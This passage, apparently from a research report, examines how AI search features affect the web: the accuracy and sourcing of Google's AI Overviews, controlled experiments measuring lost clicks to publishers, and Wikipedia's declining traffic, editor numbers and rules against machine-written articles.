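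The laboratory experiment ranked pages on relevance alone, whereas Google also uses links and site history, removes spam and decides which pages to index. The share of synthetic pages in its pool was also twice Visokay's estimate for the English web. The laboratory rankers favored machine-written pages, but in the Ahrefs and Graphite data those pages become rarer toward the top of Google's results. The experiment therefore shows that ranking by relevance alone would not protect human-written pages, and that any protection in live search must come from other signals. Yu's team calls for tests on the live web.

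### What AI Overviews say and cite

On many searches, the most prominent result is now an AI Overview instead of a web page. Its quality depends on whether the summary matches the pages it cites and whether those pages are good.

For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) entered 55,393 trending searches into Google from the United States between March 13 and April 21, 2026, and received 7,583 AI Overviews. They used a language model to split the overviews into 98,020 single-fact claims and compare each claim with the text of the cited pages. Two people rechecked 100 of the model's assessments and agreed with 98.

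The cited pages did not support 11.0 percent of the claims. For 7.0 percent of all claims, no cited page mentioned the fact. A cited page contradicted another 2.7 percent, and the cited pages disagreed with one another on 1.4 percent. In one serious contradiction described in *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), Google's AI wrongly reported that studies had found more infections among women who had an abortion, when the study in question had found a higher risk among women who decided against one.

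Google's real error rate could be lower than 11 percent. The team's crawler did not read social media pages, and the rate would drop to 5.3 percent if those pages supported every claim they might have. Weather forecasts and school closures also changed before the crawler reached the cited pages, so accurate claims looked unsupported. Some claims may have been true even though no cited page contained them. The test also misses errors when a summary accurately repeats a false page. About half of the searches concerned sports, and the 95 percent support rate for health comes from only 74 Overviews.

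Whether the sites cited in AI Overviews are more credible than the ordinary results depends on which results they are compared with. Xu and colleagues used a credibility score from 0 to 1 that combines expert and public ratings, mostly of news sites. Reuters scores 1.00 and Facebook 0.41. The cited sites averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for everything on the first page of results, which held 32 links on average, half of them to social media and video platforms. The cited sites also scored higher than the first ten links (0.73 against 0.70), but slightly lower than the first three (0.74 against 0.75) and lower than the first link (0.74 against 0.78). Searchers who would have clicked near the top therefore gain no credibility from the Overview's choice of sources, but they lose little. These averages leave out the 40 percent of citations and half of the other links that had no score.

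*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compares the results of 11,500 queries run in December 2025 through Google Search, AI Overviews and Google's chatbot model Gemini 2.5 Flash. AI Overviews appeared on 51.5 percent of a representative set of real searches, but only 13.7 percent of searches in Xu's study. Xu's share was lower because the study used trending searches, which seldom trigger an AI Overview. Grossman's team found a share of 8.1 percent for its own trending set.

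Google's ordinary results, its AI Overviews and Gemini cited very different pages. Of all the pages that either the ordinary results or the AI Overview returned for a query, only 18 percent appeared in both. Each list had about nine pages, so they shared fewer than three. This disagreement is not in itself a sign of decline, since Google's ordinary results and Bing's had even less in common. The first page listed came from one of the 1,000 most popular sites in 53 percent of Google's ordinary results, 40 percent of the AI Overviews' source lists and 33 percent of Gemini's. Both AI systems were less likely than the ordinary results to cite government and educational sites, and they cited Google's own properties, such as YouTube, more often.

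Less popular sites are not necessarily worse, and small specialist sites could benefit. On questions about American politicians, 11.4 percent of the AI Overviews' rated sources had a questionable credibility rating, nearly the same as the 10.6 percent for ordinary search. Gemini's share was 15.0 percent. The Overviews' inconsistency is a clearer weakness. When the team ran the same search twice, the two lists of sources overlapped by 78 percent for ordinary results and 66 percent for AI Overviews. Small changes of wording, such as "what's" for "what is", also affected the Overviews more than ordinary results. One AI Overview named Jake Paul the winner of a boxing match that had not yet taken place. Of the several sources it cited, only a Facebook post from a satirical sports account supported this.

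Such errors seem to have little effect on people's overall impression of Google, since participants were about as satisfied when Agarwal and Sen removed AI Overviews from their results as when they did not. But satisfaction is a weak test of accuracy, because readers who never open the cited page cannot easily spot a mistake.

These answers also cite machine-written pages. *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries* (Kakimov, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that, in searches on topics such as health and money, AI Overviews cited machine-written pages more often than human-written ones, even at the same search rank. Most of the difference came from citations outside the ordinary search results collected for the study, so AI Overviews may not benefit from whatever filtering the ranking provides. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) put 712 questions about politics,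 health and the environment to four AI search services. Its detector classified about 16 percent of the sources the study could read as machine-written, from 7 percent for ChatGPT to 28 percent for Microsoft's Copilot, with Gemini at 15 percent. The detector missed almost a third of the articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written, so the true shares may be higher.

AI tools now also cite product lists of the kind Bevendorff's team studied. Search Engine Journal reports an Ahrefs analysis of more than 26,000 pages that ChatGPT used as sources, in which "best X" lists made up nearly 44 percent of the pages. These included lists where a company ranked its own product first. One marketer told the BBC that a company could publish a list of the best waterproof shoes, put itself at the top, and appear as a source in AI Overviews and ChatGPT within days.

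## Google's AI Overviews and clicks to other sites

An AI Overview can reduce visits to the sites it cites even when it is accurate. Publishers have blamed the feature for falling traffic since Google launched it widely in 2024, and Google has disputed this. For almost two years, nobody outside Google had a controlled test. In 2024, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally monopolized search. In his September 2025 ruling on remedies, he declined to let publishers keep their pages out of Google's AI products, writing, "There can be no cure without evidence to support it" (quoted in Radsch 2026, *No Cure Without Evidence?*). Four months later, Saharsh Agarwal of the Indian School of Business and Ananya Sen of Carnegie Mellon University began an experiment that provided evidence of the feature's effect on traffic.

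### Hiding the Overviews from some users

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited American adults in January 2026 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Volunteers had to use Google as their main search engine, Chrome as their only browser, and their computer for more than filling in surveys. Those who met these conditions installed a browser extension that checked their history for the previous 20 days. To qualify, they needed at least ten active days, ten visits to Google and visits to at least 25 different sites in that period.

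According to PPC Land, 3,710 people started the screening and 1,065 entered the study. Most of the others failed a check or gave up. Agarwal and Sen removed another 43 to protect data quality, including 19 who rated Google's search results for work and so did not search like ordinary consumers.

The extension randomly assigned each participant to one of three groups. A control group of 396 saw Google's results as usual. For a second group of 374, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search page, whenever they searched. Over two weeks, it recorded what people searched for, what Google showed them and what they clicked. Participants who kept it installed earned a bonus.

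People who know what a study is testing may change their behavior. In the first two groups, more than 95 percent said afterward that they had noticed no change or were not sure. Sen told Radsch that only one participant had guessed the study was about AI Overviews.

The AI Mode group is a weaker test because many of its members left. Some uninstalled the extension, and others added a second one that returned Google to a plain list of links. If the people who most disliked AI Mode left, those who remained are no longer comparable with the control group. Agarwal and Sen expected this, made the group smaller from the start, and call its results exploratory.

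*AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), the plan registered before the experiment, set a target of about 1,500 participants. By its calculation, 125 people per group would be enough to detect a five-percentage-point change in clicks on searches with an Overview. The shortfall in participants therefore barely affects the main result, though it matters more for rare events such as clicks on ads.

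### Fewer clicks, and the same satisfaction

Google produced an Overview for about 42 percent of searches, and the extension recorded these even when it hid them. On these searches, people who saw the Overview made 0.38 organic clicks (clicks on unpaid links to outside sites) per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose Overview was hidden. The Overviews thus cut organic clicks by 38 percent. The share of searches with no organic click was 72 percent with the Overview and 54 percent without it.

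| | Overview shown | Overview hidden | No Overview to hide: control group | No Overview to hide: hidden group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organic clicks per 100 searches | 38 | 61 | 63 | 66 |
| Zero-click searches | 72% | 54% | 50% | 47% |
| Ad clicks per 100 searches | 2 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Clicks within Google per 100 searches | 12 | 10 | 13 | 12 |

The last two columns are a check on the method. When Google had no Overview to show, the extension changed nothing, so the two groups should have behaved alike. The differences between them in these columns are small enough to be due to chance.

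The figures above come from the April 2026 draft. In June, Agarwal and Sen revised the paper and put the fall at 39.8 percent, from 0.62 clicks to 0.37. The revision also covers a second phase, in which they swapped the two groups. About 60 percent of participants had kept the extension after the two weeks, Sen told Seufert in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*. After the swap, people who now saw Overviews clicked less and people who had just lost them clicked more, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren’t Lower Quality*.

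Hiding the Overviews did not measurably change the number of searches or satisfaction with Google, which both groups rated at about 4 out of 5. Ad clicks did not change measurably either, but ads drew only two clicks per 100 of these searches, so the experiment could have missed a sizeable change. Liz Reid, who heads Google Search, has conceded that some searches may get fewer ad clicks, according to Search Engine Land's *Google’s Liz Reid on AI Overviews*.

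Almost all of the lost clicks came from searches where the Overview appeared above all the organic results, as more than 80 percent of Overviews did. On those searches, organic clicks fell from 0.60 to 0.32 per search, and the first link lost about half of its clicks. Overviews further down the page had no effect (0.69 clicks per search without them, 0.68 with them). Moving an Overview down might not restore the clicks, however, because Google chooses the position and may put Overviews lower on searches where people would click anyway.

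Overviews appeared on 53 percent of informational searches, in which people want to learn something, but on only 15 percent of navigational searches, in which they want to reach a particular site, and 6 percent of searches made to buy or do something. Given the mix of searches, this means more than nine in ten Overviews were on informational searches. Agarwal and Sen found a large loss of clicks on informational searches and no measurable loss on the other two types, though their samples of those two were small. The losses therefore fall mainly on pages that explain things, which include much of what people write for one another.

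### Ten clicks in every hundred searches

Radsch states in the subtitle that AI Overviews cut clicks by 40 percent, but that figure covers only searches on which an Overview appears. Of every 100 searches, 42 have an Overview. Those 42 would produce about 26 clicks without Overviews, at 0.61 clicks per search, and produce about 16 with them, at 0.38 per search, a loss of roughly 10 clicks. The other 58 searches produce about 37 clicks in either case, so total clicks fall by about 16 percent.

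Comparing the two groups directly gives a slightly larger loss of 12 clicks per 100 searches (0.52 clicks per search in the control group and 0.64 in the group whose Overviews the extension hid). Most of the extra loss comes from searches with no Overview, where the groups differed by chance, so 10 is the better estimate. Counting by person gives a smaller loss of roughly 8 clicks per 100 searches, with a margin of error from about 4 to 12. Participants with hidden Overviews made 7.6 more clicks each over the two weeks on searches that would have shown one, and the control group made about 98 searches each.

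Many searches end without a click for reasons unrelated to AI. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*, as many as 68 percent of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a visit to an outside site. In the experiment, the share was 60 percent in the control group and 50 percent among people who saw no Overviews. People who didn't click may have read the answer in a short extract, checked a sports score or retyped the search. On the experiment's figures, AI Overviews account for about one in six zero-click searches on desktop computers.

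### Google's defense

Google gave its fullest reply to publishers before the experiment. Reid (2025) wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that total organic clicks from Google to websites had been "relatively stable" over the previous year, and that "quality clicks", after which the user does not quickly return to Google, had risen slightly. Reid attributed this to people searching more often, asking longer questions and seeing more links. According to Reid, someone who asks when the next full moon is may not click, but people who want to explore a subject still do. In a later podcast, reported in Search Engine Land's *Google’s Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*, Reid said that Overviews lead to fewer "bounce clicks", in which a user opens a page and immediately comes back.

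In their June revision, Agarwal and Sen tested the argument that Overviews mostly remove worthless visits. If that were true, the extra visits people made without Overviews should look worse. But in both groups, with and without Overviews, about 18 percent of visits ended within ten seconds with no further activity, and about 40 percent of clicks that opened in the same tab led back to the results page. There was no statistically significant difference in time spent on the site.

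The numbers are hard to reconcile with Reid's account. For every 100 searches that trigger an Overview, people who don't see it make 62 visits, about 11 of them bounces, while people who do see it make 37, about 7 of them bounces. So only four or five of the 25 lost visits would have been bounces. Even if Overviews had eliminated every bounce, that would explain fewer than half of the lost visits.

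Google may still be measuring something the experiment could not. Sen told Seufert that the extension did not record whether people bought anything, and that Google, which has far more data, might be looking at particular groups of users. But Google has not published the data behind its claim.

The argument about volume is harder to test. In July 2025 Google told investors that Overviews led to over 10 percent more searches of the kinds that show them, according to Search Engine Journal. The experiment can't rule this out. People without Overviews made five fewer searches each over the two weeks, which is about the difference expected from Google's figure, but the margin of error is plus or minus 17. Such an increase would still be far too small to make up for the lost clicks. If 100 searches without Overviews yield 61 clicks, 110 searches with Overviews yield 42. People would have to search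 60 percent more to bring the total back to 61.

Reid's statement about total traffic could still have been true in August 2025, because the total also depends on how much people use Google, which can change for reasons unrelated to Overviews. Pew Research Center found that only 18 percent of searches in March 2025 had an Overview. If each Overview reduced clicks as much as in the experiment, 7 percent more searches would have offset the loss. If 42 percent of searches had an Overview, it would take about 18 percent more. Even a stable total would not show that Overviews are harmless to publishers, since the total would have grown without them.

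Google also points to the links inside its answers. In the experiment, these links produced only about 7 percent of the organic clicks on searches with an Overview, or roughly 3 clicks per 100 searches, compared with 25 lost. Some site owners have tried to measure the value of these links by opting out of Google's AI features. *Google AI Overviews & AI Mode 0.9% Click-Through Rate* (Schwartz, 2026) described a small October 2026 study of this kind, which estimated a click-through rate of about 0.9 percent from AI Overviews and AI Mode. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) reported another site's estimate that the two features had supplied 21 percent of its clicks.

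The second result is more favorable to Google, but it comes from a single site. The opt-out also differs from the experiment because Google can still show an Overview based on other sites when one site withdraws. It therefore measures what a site gains from being cited when an Overview appears. A site can get a fifth of its clicks from these citations and still lose more than that from its ordinary links.

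### Earlier browsing data and a second experiment

Before the experiment, the best evidence came from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). It covers 900 American adults who agreed to let an app track their browsing and who made 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025. They clicked an ordinary result on 8 percent of visits to results pages with an AI summary and on 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the summary on only 1 percent of visits to pages with a summary. They stopped browsing after 26 percent of visits to pages with a summary and 16 percent of visits to pages without one.

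Google dismissed the Pew study as having "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*. The study did have weaknesses. The researchers did not see the pages that people had seen in March. They repeated the searches in April and assumed that if Google showed an Overview then, it had also shown one in March. Errors in this assumption would put some searches in the wrong group, which would usually make the gap in clicks between searches with and without Overviews look smaller.

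The other weakness, which could make the gap look larger, is that Google shows Overviews mostly for certain kinds of searches. They appeared on 60 percent of searches that began with a question word and on 8 percent of those with one or two words. Someone who asks how long to boil an egg may only want a number and might not have clicked even without an Overview, unlike someone who types the name of a bank to get to its site.

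In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, the same researchers (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) later tried to separate these effects, using a statistical model to account for the length and form of each search and for each person's habits. The odds of a click were still about half as high with an Overview, though the gap narrowed as searches got longer. The researchers say that such data cannot show whether Overviews caused the difference.

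Agarwal and Sen's experiment provides a check on comparisons like Pew's. People in their control group made 0.63 clicks per search without an Overview and 0.38 per search with one, a gap of 0.25. The Overview's effect, measured by hiding it, was a reduction of 0.23 clicks. The simple comparison was almost right in that sample, so Pew's gap probably reflects the effect of the Overviews more than Google allowed. The two studies' click rates are not comparable, because Pew counted a click only if the next page matched a link that its researchers had collected later.

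A second experiment, by Stephanie Wang, Jeffrey Gleason and colleagues, followed in August 2026. It was preregistered and included 1,100 people. Removing both AI Overviews and AI Mode raised the share of searches that led to an outside site by 8.8 percentage points, according to Lazuk (2026) in *Examining New Research, "AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals"*. Agarwal and Sen found a similar increase from hiding the Overviews, ten points, from 40 to 50 percent.

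### Who took part, and what they may not have noticed

People on a paid research panel may not search like the public. Agarwal and Sen's participants were 38 years old on average and fairly comfortable with AI tools. Overviews reduced clicks by about 0.32 per search among participants over 37 and by 0.18 among younger ones. The reduction was 0.28 among those comfortable with AI and 0.15 among the rest. A typical American adult is older than the participants but perhaps less comfortable with AI, so the study would understate the public's loss of clicks because of age and perhaps overstate it because of comfort with AI. Both differences were barely statistically significant, and Agarwal and Sen checked five characteristics, so either could be due to chance.

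The experiment covered only desktop computers. Radsch, who discussed the paper at a research seminar, expects the loss to be larger on phones, where most people search. That is plausible because an Overview takes up more of a small screen. Chapekis and colleagues note that a phone may show none of the cited sources until the user taps to see more. But people search for different things on phones, and neither experiment shows how much this difference matters.

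The experiment also lasted only two weeks. Sen told Seufert that the effect could shrink if people learn to scroll past the Overviews, or grow if Google moves toward AI Mode. Google has since made links in its AI answers more prominent, and the experiment did not test that design.

The finding on satisfaction deserves the most caution. Radsch concludes that users "gain nothing measurable", which is accurate, but the measure was a survey at the end of the two weeks. The average participant made about 98 searches and, by the calculation above, about 10 fewer visits to other sites because of the Overviews. If each avoided visit saved 30 seconds, the average participant saved about five minutes in two weeks. Agarwal conceded to Seufert that the survey could have missed small gains in convenience.

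The survey could still detect a large change, since ratings fell by more than a point in the AI Mode group. Together, the two experiments make it unlikely that Overviews greatly improve searching for most people, though Overviews may save them a little time. A better test would measure how long people take to get an answer. Agarwal and Sen registered time spent on the search page as a main outcome, but the main text of the April draft gives no result for it.

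Agarwal's explanation is that people read whatever is at the top and are as content with an Overview as with clicking a link. This would explain how clicks could fall by 40 percent without users feeling better or worse off. It would also mean that a less prominent Overview, or one that opened only on request, might preserve much of the traffic with little harm to users. Nobody has tested this, and Agarwal doubts that Google would make such a change without regulation.

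### AI Mode and the spread of Overviews

AI Mode appears to send even fewer people to other sites. Agarwal and Sen's AI Mode group made 0.36 organic clicks per search, compared with 0.52 in the control group, and 70 percent of their searches ended without an organic click, compared with 60 percent. The gap per question may be larger, because Agarwal and Sen counted a whole conversation as one search. In Wang's experiment, giving people only AI Mode cut the share of searches that led to an outside site by 18.8 percentage points and reduced clicks to news sites, Reddit and Wikipedia.

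Participants in both experiments disliked AI Mode. In Wang's, the share using rival search engines rose by 11.2 percentage points, so sites may have regained some of the lost visits through those engines. But the researchers forced AI Mode on people for every search, even when they only wanted to open a familiar website. People who choose it for a complicated question may like it more, and they may click less if they choose it for questions it answers well.

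Chatbots outside Google also seem to lead to few visits to other sites. According to *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026), 5.4 percent of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to another site, compared with 31.1 percent of Google searches. Many ChatGPT sessions are for tasks such as drafting a letter, which would never have produced a visit, so the comparison doesn't show how many visits ChatGPT replaced.

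The estimate of 10 lost clicks per 100 searches dates from January and February 2026, and Overviews have spread since. Ahrefs checked Google's results for the names of 100 global brands every week from July to September, and most of these searches now show an Overview, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Overviews Have Spread To Most Big-Brand Searches*. If Overviews reached 60 percent of all searches, and each reduced clicks as much as those in the experiment did, the loss would rise to about 14 clicks per 100. It would stay closer to 10 if the new Overviews appeared mainly on searches for brand names, because people who type a company's name usually want its site and may click through anyway.

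## Wikipedia

Wikipedia depends on a small share of its readers to pay for it and write it. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the site, estimates that about 1.5 billion people read Wikipedia each month. About 7.7 million (one in 195) donate in a year, and about 273,000 (one in 5,500) edit. In its draft plan for 2026–27, the foundation wrote that nearly 90 percent of visitors had historically arrived through Google and that this traffic was in "structural decline".

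### Bots that hid a decline

In May 2025, Maryana Iskander, then the Foundation's chief executive, said that Wikipedia's page views had not yet shown signs of decline, according to Axios' *Wikipedia weathers AI, political storms* (2025). Around the same time, the Foundation's staff noticed an unusual surge of visits that looked human, most of them from Brazil. They improved their bot-detection software and reran it on traffic from March to August 2025. Much of the surge in May and June had come from bots built to escape detection. After this correction, human page views were about 8 percent lower than in the same months of 2024. Marshall Miller, who announced the result for the Foundation in October 2025, attributed the fall to generative AI and social media.

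Nobody can count human readers exactly. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that crawlers and other bots produced more than 88 billion views in 2025. Its own count left out any article with less than 5 percent or more than 95 percent of its views from mobile devices, because such extreme shares suggest bots. The 8 percent figure overstates the fall in human readers if the 2024 totals still contain disguised bots that the new software would have caught.

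Newer figures from Villa (2026), in *Wikipedia's traffic drop*, cover only a sample of 5,000 of the roughly 40,000 articles that Wikipedia's editors list as the most important. Across eight large language editions, these articles drew 26 percent fewer views in the year to March 2026 than in 2016–2019. Views fell 15 percent in English, the smallest drop of the eight, and by more than half in Spanish and Portuguese. The Foundation does not expect the decline to stop soon. One of its targets is to keep the drop in page views from Google below 10 percent by the end of December (Datta, 2026, *Demystifying the 2026–27 Annual Plan*).

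### Changing habits

Christophe Henner, a former chair of the Foundation's board, doubts that AI summaries are the main cause. In *Wikipedia at 25* (Henner, 2026), a personal essay republished in January 2026 by the Signpost, Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, he called AI "an accelerant, not the fire". Page views across all Wikimedia projects fell by 9 percent between 2016 and 2025, from 194 billion to 177 billion a year, while the number of internet users rose by 83 percent. Henner attributes the decline to younger people scrolling instead of searching, and reading fragments instead of articles.

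DataReportal's *Digital 2025* (2025) compared estimates from the analytics company Similarweb for March 2022 and March 2025. Monthly visits to Wikipedia fell by 22.7 percent between those dates, and 36 of 50 information sites lost traffic. The period begins eight months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but the comparison has only two dates, so it cannot show how much of the fall came before the release.

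Henner's own totals suggest a more sudden change. If 2025 as a whole was 8 percent below 2024, Wikimedia projects still had about 192 billion views in 2024, almost as many as in 2016. Setting aside a spike during the pandemic, most of the decline since 2016 would then have come in 2025. A gradual change of generations would not produce that pattern. Undetected bots could, if they masked a growing loss of human readers before 2025, and Henner suspects that the real audience is smaller than the charts suggest.

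Villa's data do not fit a simple AI explanation either. English speakers took up chatbots early and in large numbers, yet the English edition held up best. The losses also varied more by subject than by language. Views of articles on mathematics, the physical sciences and technology fell by 43 to 85 percent, while biographies and geography lost less than 10 percent in half of the languages. The ranking of subjects was nearly the same in all eight editions.

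This ranking could be due to students taking homework questions to chatbots or to a move to video lessons, and a baseline that ends in 2019 cannot separate the two. Villa thinks AI is probably the biggest factor, alongside social media, apps and changes in how Google ranks pages. Neglected articles also lost a larger share of their views. In English, the most recently edited tenth of articles lost about 7 percent and the least recently edited tenth lost 34 percent. Upkeep may protect an article's traffic, or editors may simply prefer to work on articles people still read.

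### The same articles in English, German and French

Google made AI Overviews standard in the United States in May 2024 but did not offer them in Germany or France that year. To isolate the feature's effect, *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compares English Wikipedia articles with the German and French articles on the same subjects. The current version of the paper uses Wikipedia's public clickstream files, which record how many visits each article received directly from search engines each month. The data run from December 2023 to December 2024, covering five months before the rollout and eight after it.

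They estimated a difference-in-differences model for each pair of languages:

E[visits] = exp(*α* + *δ* + *β* × English × After)

*α* captures how many readers an article usually has in a given language, and *δ* captures anything that affects both languages in a given month. "English" equals 1 for English articles, and "After" equals 1 from May 2024 onward; otherwise they are 0. The percentage change in English search visits relative to the other language is *e*^*β* − 1. When the other language is German, *β* is −0.0561, which gives a relative fall of 5.45 percent.

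| Comparison language | Matched articles | Months after the rollout | Fall in English search visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 499,927 | May–December 2024 | 5.45% |
| French | 530,873 | May–December 2024 | 4.82% |
| Japanese | 315,054 | May–July 2024 | 16.53% |

The margin of error is about 3.3 to 7.6 percent for the German comparison and about 2.2 to 7.3 percent for the French one. After the rollout, search engines sent the English articles an average of 1.85 billion visits a month. Without a fall of about 5 percent, they would have sent 1.95 billion, or about 100 million more. Readers often go from one article to another, and the estimate leaves out the other pages that lost visitors would have opened.

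To check whether the languages had already been diverging, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan pretended that the rollout had happened in March 2024, and found no fall at that point. They also calculated how much the languages could have drifted apart for other reasons without erasing the result. The German result holds if each month's drift was no more than 40 percent of the largest monthly shift before the rollout, and the French result holds up to 35 percent. They call this considerable robustness, but a monthly drift as large as that earlier shift would erase the finding if it continued in the same direction. The estimate from the French comparison could also be too low. English had been gaining on French by almost 1 percent a month, and if that had continued, the loss would be about 11 percent.

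The Japanese comparison shows a much larger loss. Search visits per English article fell 15 percent, from an average of 5,836 a month to 4,947, while visits per Japanese article rose from 926 to 941. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan treat this result as support for the direction of the effect but not its size, because Google brought Overviews to Japan in August 2024, which left only three months to compare, and because readers of the Japanese edition differ more from English readers than German or French ones do. The three summer months are also a poor match for the five winter and spring months before them, because school calendars differ between countries.

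The paper's February draft put the loss at 15 percent, which shows how much the estimate depends on the method. The draft counted all page views of 52,262 English articles and compared them with versions in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese. Average daily views per English article fell 17 percent, from 1,458 to 1,216. In the other four languages together, the average fell 14 percent, from about 153 to 133. The draft compared these declines in number of views instead of percentages. English articles had almost ten times as many views, so a similar percentage decline appeared as a much larger loss. In percentage terms, the difference between the two groups is about 4 percent, close to the result in the current version.

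Google disputes the use of referrals as a metric, according to *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026). Visits are the right measure for Wikipedia because it wants readers to return, edit and donate. But they don't show whether searchers were worse off, as Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan note.

### From 5 percent to 38

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan measured a 5 percent loss across all search visits to English Wikipedia, including those from countries and searches without Overviews. Agarwal and Sen's larger figure of 38 to 40 percent covers only searches that show an Overview.

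About 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. Of every 100 search visits, then, about 40 are American. If 42 percent of those came from searches with an Overview, the share in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, the feature could have affected about 17 visits. Losing 5.45 of those 17 is a fall of about 32 percent:

5.45 / (0.40 × 0.42) ≈ 32

This check is rough because the 42 percent dates from early 2026, when Google probably showed Overviews more often than in 2024. Pew Research Center's figure of 18 percent for March 2025 gives an implied loss of 76 percent, twice what the experiment found. The two studies would match if about 36 percent of the American searches leading to Wikipedia had shown an Overview in 2024.

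That is possible, since people use Wikipedia to look things up and Overviews appear most often on searches of that kind. Google also extended the feature to the United Kingdom and India in August 2024 and to more than 100 countries in October, so it reached more than the 40 percent of English readers who are in the United States. But the 5 percent may also include losses from other causes, such as Americans taking up chatbots faster than Germans did. The check shows only that the two studies can be consistent.

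The 8 percent fall across all Wikimedia projects is about 1.3 billion page views a month. If the loss from Overviews had tripled between mid-2024 and mid-2025, from 100 million to 300 million visits a month, and each lost visit meant two lost page views, the additional loss would be 400 million page views a month, a little under a third of the fall. Henner's doubt about AI summaries therefore looks reasonable. The comparison between languages does not justify the same doubt about AI in general, because German and French readers had chatbots too, and any effect that chatbots had equally on all three languages cancels out.

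### Fewer new editors

The number of new Wikipedia editors was falling well before ChatGPT. According to Henner, new registrations fell 36 percent, from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025. If the fall had been steady, at about 5 percent a year, more than two thirds of it would have happened by 2022. Edits rose 37 percent over the same period, so there are now about twice as many edits for each new account as in 2016. Henner interprets this as a shrinking group doing more of the work. But a corrected comma counts the same as a new paragraph, so the number of edits cannot show whether the encyclopedia gained or lost knowledge. Henner says its quality has never been higher.

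*Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Liang Lyu, James Siderius and colleagues, 2025) uses difference-in-differences to compare articles whose content resembled what ChatGPT could produce with articles whose content did not. Among newly created, popular articles, editing and viewing fell more after November 2022 for those that resembled ChatGPT's output. One would expect this if people skip Wikipedia when a chatbot covers the subject equally well.

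The study is only four pages long and concerns the first version of ChatGPT, which had far less knowledge than current models. It also compares two groups of articles on the same site, so if ChatGPT drew editors away from every subject, the study would miss the loss common to both groups. The gap between the groups would overstate Wikipedia's total loss if those editors moved to subjects that ChatGPT handled badly.

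Wikipedia can also lose contributors when it loses readers. The Wikimedia Foundation (2026) wrote in March that the drop in readers was already affecting the number of new accounts and contributions. The best evidence that an audience motivates volunteers comes from 2005, when the Chinese government blocked Wikipedia. People outside mainland China could still edit the Chinese edition, but they had lost most of their readers. Xiaoquan Zhang and Feng Zhu (2011) found that these editors cut their contributions by about 43 percent on average.

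An audience that shrinks by a few percent a year will have a weaker effect than the block, because the block was sudden and editors knew about it. Editors may also count a chatbot's users as part of their audience. Henner thinks Wikipedia's content probably reaches more people than ever through search results and AI assistants, but "our editors don't feel it". The Foundation plans to show editors more about how readers use their work, possibly including how often other websites link to an article.

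### Machine-written articles and the rules against them

Wikipedia has taken in much less machine-written text than the rest of the web. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Creston Brooks, Samuel Eggert and Denis Peskoff, 2024) tested articles created in August 2024 with two detectors, each set to flag 1 percent of articles from before ChatGPT. The detectors flagged over 5 percent of new English articles and smaller shares in German, French and Italian. If they caught 90 percent of machine-written articles, a flagged share of 5 percent would mean that about 4.5 percent were machine-written. Graphite, using other detectors, found that nearly half of new articles on the wider web later that year were mostly machine-written.

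The flagged articles were usually worse than others. Many promoted a person or business, or took sides on a controversial subject, and they tended to have fewer sources. Some of those faults probably come from the people who posted the articles rather than from the AI. Companies have tried to plant flattering articles since Wikipedia's early years, and chatbots make that easier.

Wiki Education, a nonprofit that helps university students write for Wikipedia, ran the AI-text detector Pangram on 3,078 articles that participants in its programs had created since 2022. The detector flagged 178, or about 6 percent. Only about 7 percent of the flagged articles cited sources that did not exist. In more than two thirds, however, reviewers found citations to real sources that did not contain the information attributed to them. Students are not typical editors, but this kind of error is serious for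 an encyclopedia whose readers rely on its footnotes. A volunteer may need hours to check the sources of an article that a chatbot can write in a minute.

Editors of the English edition responded by tightening the rules in three steps. In August 2025 they allowed administrators to delete a page without the usual week of discussion if it showed clear signs that nobody had reviewed a chatbot's output. The signs include sentences addressed to the chatbot's user and citations to works that do not exist. In November 2025 they adopted a guideline against using language models to write new articles from scratch. In March 2026 they extended the restriction to existing articles, so editors may no longer use a language model to generate or rewrite article text. Editors may still ask a model for small corrections to their own writing, or use one for a first translation from another edition, provided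 they check the result.

Volunteer editors also objected to the Wikimedia Foundation's plan to test AI-written summaries at the top of articles, and the Foundation suspended the trial in June 2025.

These rules work best against careless use. A person who removes the telltale phrases and checks that every cited work exists will not trigger the fast deletion rule, even if the sources don't support the text. Detectors are a weak substitute because they also flag human writing. If 4.5 percent of articles were AI-generated and a detector wrongly flagged 1 percent of the human-written ones, nearly one flag in five would fall on a human author. Enforcement therefore depends on experienced editors reading new articles closely, and their numbers are not growing. Each language edition makes its own rules, so the English restrictions do not apply elsewhere.

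### Editions with few speakers

Small editions have the least protection, because a handful of people may be responsible for thousands of articles. Jacob Judah reported in *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (MIT Technology Review, 2025) that people who did not speak Greenlandic had written almost all of the Greenlandic edition's roughly 1,500 articles, increasingly with machine translation. Kenneth Wehr, who ran the edition, deleted most of it and then asked to close it, and the committee responsible for Wikipedia's languages agreed. Volunteers working on four African languages told Judah that between 40 and 60 percent of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations.

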